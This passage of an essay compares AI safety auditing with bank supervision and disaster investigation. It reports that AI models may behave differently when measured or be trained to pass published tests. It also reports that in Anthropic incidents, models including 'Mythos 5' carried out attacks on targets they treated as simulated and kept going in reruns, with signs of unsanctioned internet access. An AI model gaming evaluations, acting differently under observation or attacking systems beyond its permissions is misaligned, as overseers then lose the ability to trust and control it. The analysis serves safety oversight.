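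Bank supervisors also keep much of what they learn secret, but they can order a bank to act on it. METR can only publish and persuade, so redactions weaken it more than secrecy weakens a supervisor. Legal power alone would not be enough, since the Federal Reserve had it and still acted too slowly on Silicon Valley Bank. Gyges is right that METR is not a regulator, but evaluators without authority can still find a bad assumption, as METR did in February.

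*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a different doubt about auditing AI companies, arguing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, and that developers may have trained their models to do well on the published tests. A bank supervisor can at least count the days when losses exceeded the forecast, whereas an AI auditor who confirms that a company followed its own policy still doesn't know whether the policy works.

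### Where the comparison with AI is weak

An assumption about an AI model may be true when a developer tests it and false for the next model a few months later, whereas an engineer's assumption about a river or coastline can remain sound for decades because these change slowly. This makes hidden assumptions more dangerous in AI, because the developer has to find them again for each new model.

Unlike a tsunami, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being measured. The closest precedents are the hijackers who studied airport security and the banks that arranged their assets to suit a stress test. With AI, much of the evidence also comes from the model under test. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models treated their targets as simulated in their written reasoning. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was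 biased towards continuing the task, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models had written.

The short record of AI safety measures is another disadvantage. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, and nobody has seen how any developer's safeguards perform in a catastrophe. Anthropic's case that its models are free of severe hidden misalignment rests partly on its experience with earlier models. That experience is relevant, but like TEPCO's tsunami records, it covers a short period and doesn't include the event that matters most. Developers cannot run a backtest for harms without precedent or reliably estimate their frequency.

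In other ways AI is much easier to study. Anthropic could restart a model from a chosen point in an incident and change the information it received, whereas historians cannot rerun a war. Stronger evidence that its surroundings were real hardly changed Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it continued in most reruns. The good outcome may therefore have been luck, a possibility that investigators of other disasters can seldom test so directly.

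Developers also have records of the occasions when nothing went wrong, which most disaster researchers lack. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a model review the 9.2 million flagged by its first scan. It found the four known incidents and no others as serious. An earlier, narrower search had missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident, so a search that finds no new incidents is still only as reliable as the company's choice of which transcripts to search and what to look for.

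Small incidents are common enough for developers to learn from them within weeks. Reruns and old transcripts are most useful for studying misbehaviour that already occurs on a small scale. Developers can learn much less from them about a harm that requires abilities no current model has, or that depends on how thousands of companies and governments would respond.
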